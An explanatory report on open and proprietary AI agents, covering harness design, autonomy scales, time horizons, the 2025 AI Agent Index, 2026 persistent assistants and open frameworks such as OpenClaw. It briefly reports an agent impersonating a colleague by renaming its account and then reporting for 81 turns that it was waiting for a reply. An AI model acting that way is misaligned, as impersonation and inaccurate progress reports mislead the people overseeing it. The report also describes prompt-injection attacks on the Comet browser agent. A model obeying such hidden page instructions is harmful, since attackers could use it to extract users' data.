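# Open and Proprietary AI Agents: Who Builds Them and How Fast They Spread

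## What is an AI agent, and which parts of it can be open?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to pursue a goal over many steps. A language model by itself, the kind of system behind a chatbot, takes in text and produces text. In an agent, software around the model carries out the actions it requests, such as opening a file, running a program or booking a train, and feeds the results back to it. People use agents to repair software, fill in web forms, gather research and move records between office systems. Interest rose steeply in 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agent products, counts more than twice as many research papers on agents in that year as in 2020 to 2024 together.

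Some companies sell agents whose workings no outsider can inspect, while others publish the software, and sometimes the model, for anyone to copy. Free, ready-made agent software may shorten the time until autonomous systems are widely available, but whether it does depends on which meanings of "agent", "open", "autonomous" and "available" one uses.

Scholars have never agreed on one definition of an agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model plus a harness, a short definition that suits engineers. The harness is the software that runs the agent's loop. It holds the prompts, executes the tools, keeps the memory, enforces permissions and handles errors.

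### One run, step by step

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. A developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts contains program code, and the tests are short programs that check whether the code works correctly. The harness sends the model this request with standing instructions and a list of the available tools.

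The model requests actions, and the harness carries them out. On its first turn, the model outputs a structured request to run the tests. The harness runs them on the developer's machine and sends the result, three failures, back to the model as new text. On the second turn, the model requests the contents of two files, the faulty code and its tests. On the third, it requests an edit to auth.ts and another run of the tests, and all three pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in one sentence, and the loop ends because that reply contains no tool request.

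*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the final reply, so turn counts from OpenAI and Anthropic are not comparable. The harness appends every tool result to the prompt and sends the model the whole history again at each step. Over a long run, the prompt can therefore approach the limit of the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process in one call. When this happens, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, notes that a summary tuned to the task may omit a safety rule because the rule never comes up until the agent breaks it.

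The software ends the loop when the model replies without requesting a tool, or when the loop reaches a cap on turns or spending. With a cap of two turns, the example above would have ended before the edit. The harness can also refuse a tool request. The model then receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

The loop ordinarily ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for users, the model does this when it judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context. The basic loop doesn't check that judgement, so this ending doesn't guarantee that the task is done. In the example, the tests check the model's judgement, but only because the model requested a second run.

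### Five layers, each open or closed

An agent has up to five layers, and different organisations may own them. People often call a whole agent "open" when only one part of it is.

| Layer | What it does | Open example | Closed example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the text and the tool requests | Moonshot AI's Kimi models | OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Harness | Runs the loop around the model | OpenAI's Codex CLI | Anthropic's Claude Code |
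| Framework | Gives developers a reusable library for building harnesses | Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic's Agent SDK, which ships the Claude Code loop as a compiled program |
| Tools | Carry out actions, such as a web search or a change to a customer record | Servers for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting tools | Software vendors' proprietary connectors |
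| Finished product | Packages the other layers for a user | ByteDance's Agent TARS | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent |

The model and the harness matter most, and agents exist in all four combinations of open and closed. In ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI owns the model and the software around it, and both are closed. Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal, has an open harness because OpenAI publishes its source code, but by default it sends requests to OpenAI's closed models. Bolin notes that users can change the address these requests go to. If a developer points Codex CLI to a compatible server running gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released for download, both the model and the harness are open.

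The remaining combination is a closed harness on an open model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, but its own agent is not among the seven products for which Staufer and colleagues found a published harness or framework. They classed the other 23 as fully closed, and most of the 30 depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. An open harness thus often runs on a model that its users cannot download.

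The layers can also fail separately. Wang and colleagues scanned the logs of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Without the logs, these failures would have looked like the model's mistakes.

### Why open weights are not open source

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. "Open weights" means people can download those numbers, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer discloses the training data. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware and adapt it by further training, and the developer cannot take the copy back. People can use a closed model only through the owner's product or paid interface.

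Open-source AI requires more than downloadable weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, wrote a separate definition for AI because machine-learning systems combine code with data and learned weights. Under it, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers need not release data they cannot lawfully share, but they must describe it. The Initiative applies the same test to weights on their own, so making them available for download does not make them "open source weights".

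Few well-known models meet the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe. A Swiss public consortium did release its national model with weights, data and training code, which shows that the standard is attainable. When the definition appeared in 2024, Meta was the prominent example of a company that fell short of it. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* reported that Meta's chief executive praised open source AI while the company released its Llama models under its own modified licence and without information on the data.

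Unreleased training data does little to slow the spread of agents, because running an agent requires a model's weights but not the data it was trained on. That data matters a good deal to anyone who wants to find out why a model behaves as it does, or to rebuild it without a particular flaw.

### How much the agent does alone

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the usual scale for autonomy. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user, and names each of its five levels after the user's role. To show how the levels differ, it describes how an agent at each level would handle the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

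- **L1, operator.** The user plans and does the work. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request.
- **L2, collaborator.** User and agent agree a plan and divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's part at any moment.
- **L3, consultant.** The agent plans and carries out the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert advice. The user can comment or pause the run but may have no way to take over.
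- **L4, approver.** The agent turns to the user only for obstacles, such as a login page, and for actions that need a signature.
- **L5, observer.** The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reprints an older scale beside the one by Feng and colleagues. The older scale names the AI's role, with "consultant" at level 2 and "collaborator" at level 3. Feng and colleagues name the user's role, so the same word can mean a different degree of AI independence on each scale.

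Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A strong model may have to ask before every action, while a persistent agent, one that keeps working after the user has left, may only be able to use a calculator. Claude Code supports this. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, in Manual mode the harness asks the developer before it edits files or runs commands. In Auto mode a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking. The developer can switch between the two with a keystroke, and the model and tools stay the same. Recent versions start interactive sessions in Auto.

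Feng and colleagues propose to assign an agent's autonomy level by running it on a set of tasks without help, then adding help step by step until it passes. The level depends on how much help the agent needs, which is close to the capability they set out to separate from autonomy.

### How long a task the agent can finish

Capability is commonly measured by the time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To calculate it, METR hires professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent six times on every task, fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds where the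 curve crosses 50%.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works alone for two hours. The agent's chance of success also varies from task to task, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. In METR's example, an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5 was then rated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

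The human baseline is someone new to the project. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with clear success criteria, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but since May 2026 it has still warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The original paper attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better "ability to adapt to mistakes". Simple arithmetic shows why both should matter so much.

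### How errors add up, and how agents escape the sum

Suppose a task needs N steps, and each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that every step succeeds is p^N, so small changes in p have a large effect on long tasks. At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps without error about 37% of the time. At 95% per step, the chance is less than 1%, and at 99.9% it is about 90%.

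The formula assumes that every error is fatal and that errors are independent, but neither is true of real agents. In the bug-fixing run, a bad edit on the third turn would have made the tests fail again. The model would have seen the failure message and could have tried another edit, so the mistake would have added a turn or two without ending the task. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a three-state model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. Without recovery, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten survive. They chose these probabilities for illustration and did not measure them.

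Dependence between errors can make results worse than the formula predicts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model's earlier mistakes can lower its later accuracy when they remain in its prompt. Wang and colleagues cite an early GPT-4 coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. They caution that harder tasks may explain part of such gaps.

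Their own study followed 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, evidence against the error turned up before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents recover and succeed. It does show how badly some runs fail. In one log they discuss, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

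*The Horizon Gap* calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Its survey of the evidence suggests that runs tend either to go well or to derail completely, and that researchers cannot yet predict which. Careful engineering can greatly improve the odds of success. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports doing so by splitting the work into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors along the way. This approach suits work that divides cleanly, and a tangled bug may not. Repair also depends on whether the agent can undo its mistakes. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but it cannot reverse a change to a remote database.

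### Three senses of "available"

An ability can exist in a laboratory before the public can obtain it, and the public may be able to obtain it before many people use it. These stages can be days or years apart, so a claim about "availability" is unclear unless it specifies which stage it refers to.

Outsiders know little about agents at the laboratory stage. METR tests some models before release but publishes a time horizon only once the model is public. Staufer and colleagues leave out company-internal agents and limited pre-releases, so their survey covers only products the public can get. People can get an agent by paying for a closed service, which the owner may change or withdraw, or by downloading an open harness and open weights, which they can keep.

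Two delays follow from these distinctions. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level and an open-weight model matching it. The adoption lag is the time between an ability becoming available and people ordinarily using it. Published agent software can make a harness available to anyone on the day of release, but ordinary use may come much later. Developers may also use a model without running it in production, meaning live service. In the developer survey that Mozilla reports, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but the open models reached production 12 percentage points less often.

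## Which companies sell agents, and what do they let them do?

Companies sell agents that write software, operate websites and automate office work. Since autumn 2026 they have also sold persistent assistants that run errands around the clock. Much of what outsiders know about the market through 2025 comes from the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which Staufer and colleagues recorded the same kinds of facts about each of 30 products. The main sources on the later assistants are company announcements and press reports.

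### How 95 candidates became 30

Staufer and colleagues asked AI research tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google which agents were the most significant on the market, and got 95 candidates. They compared the list with existing directories, consulted two experts on Chinese products, and then screened every candidate.

To qualify as agentic, each agent had to reach at least L2 on the five-level autonomy scale, make three or more tool calls on its own in pursuit of a general goal, have write access to a computer, and handle vague instructions and new tasks. To qualify as significant, it needed at least one of heavy search traffic, a large following on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer worth $1 billion or more, or a developer that had joined certain industry safety bodies or pledges. Finally, it had to be publicly available, usable without engineering skills, and suited to general work.

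The last rule admits some coding agents and excludes others. The Index includes Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI because an agent that can write and run programs can do almost any task on a computer. It excludes GitHub's Copilot because that tool is only for coding. Anysphere's Cursor, Cognition's Devin and Google's Jules are also among the rejected candidates, so the Index doesn't record the models or permissions of several well-known coding agents.

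Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each product. The fields cover the product, the company behind it, the technology, the user's control over the agent, how the agent interacts with websites and other software, and its safety. The team found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. A second annotator reviewed every entry. The team worked from documentation, websites and demonstrations and did not test the agents' behaviour, so the entries record what companies disclose, which may differ from what their products do. Companies had four weeks to correct the drafts, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

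### Who makes them, and whose models they run on

Companies incorporated in the United States make 21 of the 30 agents, and those incorporated in China make five. The 21 American agents come from 13 companies, according to the list on the AI Agent Index website, with five from OpenAI and three from Google. The remaining four of the 30 come from SAP and n8n in Germany, Opera in Norway, and Manus, which is legally based in the Cayman Islands.

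The Index lists 23 fully closed products and seven with a published harness or framework: Codex, Gemini CLI, n8n, Browser Use, Writer's Action Agent, Alibaba's Mobile-Agent and ByteDance's Agent TARS.

Only the leading AI laboratories and the Chinese developers run their own models. Most of the others depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a price rise, an outage or a flaw in one family can affect many products at once. Nine of the enterprise products give customers some protection by letting them choose among models from different companies. Others offer no choice. HubSpot's agents, for example, run only on OpenAI's models.

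The table shows how autonomy and disclosure vary with the kind of product. The Index files general-purpose coding agents under chat.

| Kind of product | Agents | Usual autonomy | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, including general coding agents | 12 | L1 to L3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | L4 to L5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | L1 to L2 while a customer designs the agent, L3 to L5 once it runs | 69 of 104 (66%) |

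### Coding agents

Claude Code runs on whichever of Anthropic's Claude models the user picks. It reads and edits files, runs commands in the terminal and connects to other services through the Model Context Protocol. The cheapest subscription that included it at the end of 2025 cost $20 a month. Staufer and colleagues recorded that it was read-only by default, needed the user's permission to edit a file or run a command, and could write only inside the folder where the user had started it. They rated it L1 to L4 because a user could also switch on automatic approval.

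That entry is already out of date, since recent versions start interactive sessions in Auto mode. The models behind the products also change. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and advised users to start with Claude Opus 5.5 for most coding, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026). A developer can therefore have a more capable agent from one week to the next without switching products.

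Codex, which runs on OpenAI's models by default, has much the same access to files and commands. Staufer and colleagues found that such coding agents generally ask before editing files or running commands. Developers get many chances to intervene but also have to click through many prompts, which helps explain the appeal of automatic approval.

### Browser agents

A browser agent clicks, types and moves between pages as a person would. The five in the Index are Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Opera's Neon, and the products from Alibaba and ByteDance. Chinese developers more often build agents that can operate a phone or a whole computer.

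These agents have the highest autonomy of any kind in the Index and give the user the fewest chances to step in. If they pause at all, it is for risky steps such as logging in or paying. According to Staufer and colleagues, Comet works through a request without such pauses, and the user cannot easily steer it until it finishes. ChatGPT Agent, which the Index lists under chat although it also operates websites, works in a virtual computer on OpenAI's servers and needs the user's approval for steps such as a checkout. Staufer and colleagues rated ChatGPT Agent's autonomy L2 to L4 and Comet's L4 to L5.

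Acting alone on the open web exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In 2025 security researchers showed that attackers could use malicious pages to give Comet commands, and specially made links to extract data from services the user had connected. Perplexity has published research on defences, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no outside testing.

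People and websites often cannot tell that they are dealing with an agent. For 21 of the 30 products, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing this by default. Six products send web requests that look like those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so websites can confirm where they came from. This matters now that some sites block agents.

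### Enterprise agent builders

Microsoft, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP, IBM, Google and OpenAI sell tools that businesses can use to build their own agents. In most of these tools, an employee arranges steps on a visual canvas and chooses what triggers the agent, what it may access and where it must stop. Most of the agents update customer records through connectors to the company's other software.

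At HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, the user's role shrinks after the design stage. A customer's employee creates a Breeze agent by filling in a template. By default the agent's actions require approval, but an agent triggered by a change in the customer's data can run in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues put HubSpot's agents at L1 to L3 during design and L5 in operation. These agents work mostly on internal databases, so their mistakes are less likely to reach outsiders than a browser agent's.

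Responsibility is hard to assign in this arrangement because HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will devise, and the customers cannot inspect the model. The documentation for seven of the 13 enterprise products describes optional guardrails that customers can set up, but no sandbox, a sealed environment that limits the damage an agent can do. Four of the 30 products, three of them enterprise builders, have no documented way to stop a running agent.

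### What the companies do not publish about safety

The Index has eight safety fields for each of its 30 products, including guardrails, evaluations, outside testing and known incidents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 products and no information on third-party testing for 23. Nine products had published scores on capability benchmarks, often without accompanying safety results.

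Company size explains part of the pattern. The large American laboratories publish the most, and several of their products are in the chat category, which makes that category look better than the others. Claude Code was the only product with an entry in all eight fields, while the products from Moonshot AI and Manus had one each. Only one of the five Chinese agents had a documented safety framework, though the researchers caution that Chinese companies may have unpublished policies.

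Even the full entries can overstate how well a product has been tested. Staufer and colleagues credit four systems, including Claude Code, with a system card (a public account of risks and test results) that covers the agent as well as the model. But in their published entry for Claude Code, they answer the questions on evaluations and outside testing by pointing to the card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. The same model can behave differently with other tools and permissions, so tests of the model don't establish how safe the finished product is.

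The 30 products are a sample of large and visible ones as of 31 December 2025. The selection favours well-funded companies, leaves out narrow coding tools and agents that firms use only internally, and relies on documents in English and Mandarin. It also predates the products that brought always-on agents to millions of people within a year.

### The persistent assistants of 2026

A chatbot needs little more than a model and a conversation, but an agent that works through the night also needs somewhere to run software, store files and track unfinished jobs, as Shivam explains in *Chatbots to always-on AI*. The large companies give each agent a virtual computer in a data centre, so it can work while the user's laptop or phone is off. OpenClaw, an open project, had already drawn wide attention to agents early in the year.

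Meta launched Muse in the US and Canada on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls it the first personal AI agent "Built for Everyone". People message it through its own app, the web or WhatsApp, and it shops, fills in forms, books travel, sends emails and tracks prices. It runs on Meta's Muse Spark model.

OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which live inside ChatGPT. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot ran on the GPT-6 Astra model at launch and could connect to more than 4,000 apps. By December, more than 10,000 plug-ins and services were available. A user might, for example, have a Dot monitor an internet bill, flag a price rise and look for a better deal. Since November, one Dot can also work on several of the user's own computers, for instance testing an app on a second machine while the developer writes code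 on the first, so coding agents and personal assistants are becoming hard to tell apart.

Google's Gemini Spark works in the background across Gmail, Docs and Sheets. It can take information from emails, organise it in a spreadsheet and keep a calendar up to date. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026) also lists Grok Bots, from Elon Musk's AI company, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork as rivals to Dots. On 21 October, three weeks after Dots appeared, Anthropic released a closer competitor, Claude Duet, as a research preview. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes it as an assistant for professionals and small business owners that sends a brief each morning and continues tasks while the user is away. Microsoft, Apple and a startup called Instinct are in the same market.

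The table compares the three products launched in September and October, using the latest terms that their makers or the press had given by early December. The terms for Duet date from October.

| | Muse | Dots | Claude Duet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Meta's Muse Spark | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at launch | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Cheapest access | Free with a usage cap; paid plans at $20 and $100 a month | ChatGPT Plus, $20 a month | Claude Pro, $20 a month, through a waitlist |
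| Regions | US, Canada, UK | Worldwide for Plus subscribers | US |
| Waits for the user before | Sending an email or buying something | Whatever the user's rules specify; password changes stay with the user | Sending a message, paying, signing or deleting |

### What a persistent assistant may do without asking

All of these companies advertise that the user stays in control, but they set different limits on what an agent may do without approval. Google told customers that Spark asks before high-stakes actions such as spending money or sending email. OpenAI lets the user write Custom Rules that sort actions into those a Dot may take alone, those that need approval and those it may never take. When a Dot has no assignment, it does "proactive research" through connected apps, during which it can read but not send or change anything.

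Anthropic has set some limits on Duet that the user cannot lift. According to Business Today's *An AI assistant that works without being asked?*, Duet shows the proposed action and waits for approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes something. It may not trade securities or move money between accounts, even with permission. The classifier used in Claude Code, not the user, approves other actions, which make up much of Duet's work. Anthropic also keeps passwords hidden from the model and screens outgoing messages for sensitive information.

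Meta promises that Muse cannot buy anything or send an email without approval. A second system, Sentinel, monitors what Muse does, and The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) describes a security agent that compares Muse's actions with the permissions the user has granted. Journalists who tried Muse for Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* found that the default setting prompted the user for only some actions. That is consistent with Meta's promise if the other actions are minor, but it leaves much of the decision about what counts as minor to Meta.

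On Feng and colleagues' scale, a user who approves purchases and emails is an approver (L4). Routine monitoring, where the user only reads the results, is closer to L5. The levels describe an agent's design, and more people may be involved in the work than the user sees. Meta has tested a service in which human contractors take over phone calls that Muse cannot complete, such as calls to book appointments.

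Approval rules do not catch every kind of fault. In the week before Muse's British launch, Reuters reported that Meta employees had complained about its performance. In one case it delivered a message containing random bank balances. According to The Paypers, most of the reported problems appear to have come from a bug that Meta has since fixed.

### Who can get one, and how many people have

The companies use price, region and waiting lists to control how fast their assistants spread. At launch, individuals could get a Dot only if they had a $100-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan and lived outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI tested Dots with some Plus subscribers in November. On 2 December it opened them to everyone on the $20 Plus plan, as Bonifacic reports in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026). The expansion also covered the excluded European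 countries. In September, an administrator had to turn Dots on for business customers on Enterprise plans. They are now on by default, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026).

The lowest monthly fee for a Dot fell by four-fifths in nine weeks, and the timing seems to have depended on computing costs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that the company began with Pro subscribers because Dots need so much computing and because a small launch would show how people used them. Samir Ahmed, who led the work, credited the expansion to models that do more with less text. Anthropic faces the same constraint. Duet checks a user's accounts every few hours because constant checking would use up the plan's limits much faster.

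Meta has priced its agent more generously but expanded to new regions more slowly. Muse launched in Britain in late November for adults only, and most everyday tasks are free. Before the launch, Meta held talks with the UK's data protection and competition regulators. It agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme and changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter, reports that Mark Zuckerberg cited computing demands as one reason for not launching worldwide, and that he wants a more than tenfold improvement in cost efficiency within a year. Meta has set Indian prices of 1,799 and 8,999 rupees for the two paid plans, but had not launched there by early November.

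Figures for Muse's users vary widely with what they count. Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts within six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer use it regularly. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, drawing on internal data from some weeks after the launch, reports that more than 3 million people typed at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used Muse in any way. Zuckerberg told investors in October that about a quarter of the 10 million used it on a typical day, according to the Banyan Hill newsletter. Apart from the Sensor Tower estimate, these are Meta's own numbers for a free product in its first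 weeks, and they don't show how many people will keep using it or how much they let it do.

The totals that accompanied the December expansion of Dots covered all of ChatGPT, which had 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying. These totals give a rough upper limit on how many people could have a Dot, but not the actual number.

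## Which open projects build agents, and how have they changed?

Many open frameworks for building agents were made to fix problems in earlier ones. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, traced 15 open frameworks on GitHub from late 2022 to March 2026 and concluded that each wave responded to the shortcomings of the one before. The dates don't fully fit this account, which places LangChain after AutoGPT although LangChain is five months older. The researchers also chose projects that were still prominent in 2026, so they mostly leave out designs that failed completely.

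### AutoGPT's open-ended loop

AutoGPT appeared in March 2023. A user gave it a goal in ordinary language, and it ran the agent loop without a prewritten plan. Demonstrations on social media seemed to show it researching a subject, writing code and planning a trip by itself. In April 2023, the project gained about 112,000 GitHub stars, which work like public bookmarks.

In practice it tended to repeat itself. The loop had no reliable test of whether a step had made progress toward the goal, so the model could set itself a task it had already done. Each pass required another paid call to a model, so a stuck agent kept costing its owner money. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this helped end the boom within months, though they did not test the explanation.

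Claude Code and Codex run much the same loop as earlier agents. They probably do better because newer models make fewer mistakes per step and because the harness can cap turns, ask for permission and run tests. In 2023 developers didn't have models this reliable, so they left fewer decisions to the model.

### Chains and graphs

A LangChain program was originally a chain, a finite series of steps that the developer fixed in advance, so it could not run forever. One chain might fetch a document, prompt the model to summarize it, and prompt the model again to draft an email from the summary.

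A chain also cannot easily return to an earlier step. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that chains worked poorly for tasks that depend on remembering what has happened so far, such as repeating a step until it succeeds. That weakness led LangChain's developers to create LangGraph in August 2023.

In LangGraph, the developer lays out the work as a graph. Each node does one job, such as calling a model or running a tool, and reads and writes a shared record called the state. Edges determine which node runs next, and an edge can lead back to an earlier node. A refund agent could return a draft for correction when a check fails, then stop for a manager's approval before it pays. According to Agents-OSS's *AI Agent OSS, curated*, a directory of open agent software, LangGraph saves the state at every node, so a run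 can wait for a person or restart after a crash. LangGraph requires extra code, even for a simple agent.

Wang, Xu and colleagues describe LangGraph's graph as acyclic, meaning that it contains no loops. That contradicts the reason they give for LangGraph's existence. The directory's description, in which edges can form loops, fits better.

### Agents with job titles

Other projects divided the work among several agents, so that one could check or continue what another had done. MetaGPT (June 2023) imitates a software company by giving agents different jobs and making them follow standard operating procedures, the written routines that human teams use. Microsoft's AutoGen (August 2023) treats a task as a conversation, in which one agent might write a program and another run it and report any errors. CrewAI (October 2023) assigns each agent a role and a list of tasks within a "crew".

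Dividing work among several agents did not stop them from getting stuck. Wang, Xu and colleagues sorted 8,710 discussions from agent projects on GitHub up to July 2025 by the problem that developers raised. Trouble with ending a task, including infinite loops, accounted for 25.6%. Performance problems, such as agents losing the history of a conversation, made up about 25%, and faults with tools 14%. Clashes between software versions affected more than 23% of projects. Developers commonly combined several frameworks in one project, which makes such clashes more likely. People open discussions when something breaks, so these figures show which problems are most common, not how often agents fail.

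### Kits from the model companies

In late 2024, companies that supply models began to publish their own frameworks. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, released smolagents in December 2024. In this small library, the model acts by writing code, so a single reply can combine several tool calls. OpenAI's Agents SDK followed in March 2025. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) and Microsoft's Agent Framework date from April 2025. Microsoft's framework succeeds AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, the company's older business library.

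These kits address the maintenance problem more than any flaw in the loop. A company that controls both the model's interface and the library can change them together. Microsoft's customers now have one library to follow instead of two. But developers also depend more on one supplier's decisions. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a famous backer guarantees a lasting community, citing how few outsiders contribute to OpenAI's kit.

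### Open coding agents

A framework leaves the developer to build an agent, while open coding agents are finished harnesses that a programmer can install and use the same day. They went back to the open-ended loop but limited the damage it could do. OpenHands edits files and runs tests inside a sandbox, although long runs use many paid tokens. opencode lets the user define several agents and set whether each may read, edit or run commands freely, only after asking, or not at all. The model companies OpenAI and Google have their own versions, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

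These projects all publish their code but differ in the models they use.

| Project | What is open | Models it uses |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | Code | Paid models at launch |
| LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT | Code | Whichever the developer connects |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, Google ADK | Code | The publisher's closed models first, with others possible |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, smolagents | Code | Whichever the developer connects |
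| OpenHands, opencode | Code | Whichever the user connects |
| Codex CLI | Code | OpenAI's closed models by default; open ones through a compatible server |
| Gemini CLI | Code | Google's closed Gemini models |

Projects that publish their code also grant different rights to users. LangGraph, OpenHands and opencode use the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the software. The workflow builder n8n lets companies run its code internally but bars them from reselling it as a hosted service. This restriction makes n8n source-available rather than open source under the Open Source Initiative's rules.

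### How OpenClaw works

Most of these projects were for programmers, and their agents waited for someone to start them. OpenClaw runs continuously and exchanges messages with its owner through ordinary chat apps. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, made the first commit (a saved change to the code) on 25 November 2025, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. Steinberger says he built the first version in an hour, according to *Chancen der KI* (2026), an interview in the Austrian magazine *trend*.

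UN University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes the agent's design, in which one long-running program on the user's computer, the Gateway, connects the chat apps, the tools and a language model. A message on WhatsApp, Telegram or another channel triggers the agent. It can then read files, operate the browser or send email, and it replies in the same chat.

The Gateway also wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, even if no message has arrived. The agent reads a checklist in a file named HEARTBEAT.md, decides whether anything needs doing, and either contacts the user or goes idle again. For example, if the checklist mentions a late parcel, the agent could check the tracking page each time it wakes and message the user only when the parcel has moved. Timers and outside events, such as a message from a colleague, can also start the loop.

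OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files on the user's disk. The user can open and correct them, and they remain in place if the user switches to another model.

OpenClaw stores its memory files on the user's machine, but a user who connects it to a hosted model, such as Claude, sends the model's provider the conversation and whatever the agent reads. UN University emphasises that the user's data stays on the user's machine, but this is fully true only if the user runs a model locally, which OpenClaw also allows.

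UN University also argues that OpenClaw brought agents to anyone who could type a WhatsApp message, but installing it safely takes more skill. One of its maintainers warned that people who could not use a command line should avoid OpenClaw. According to Agents-OSS, it is designed for a single operator, and tools in its main session act directly on the computer unless the user sets up a sandbox.

### From one programmer to a foundation

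Steinberger first called the project Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and settled on OpenClaw after trademark complaints from Anthropic, according to a personal blog, gu-log's *Remember when everyone was panic-buying Mac Minis to run OpenClaw* (2026). By 15 February 2026, less than three months after its first commit, the project had 10,000 commits from 600 contributors, according to Willison.

That weekend Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation. Gizmodo reports that Meta had also tried to buy the project. In a statement published in MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*, Steinberger said he wanted OpenClaw to stay open source and thought OpenAI was the best place to extend its reach.

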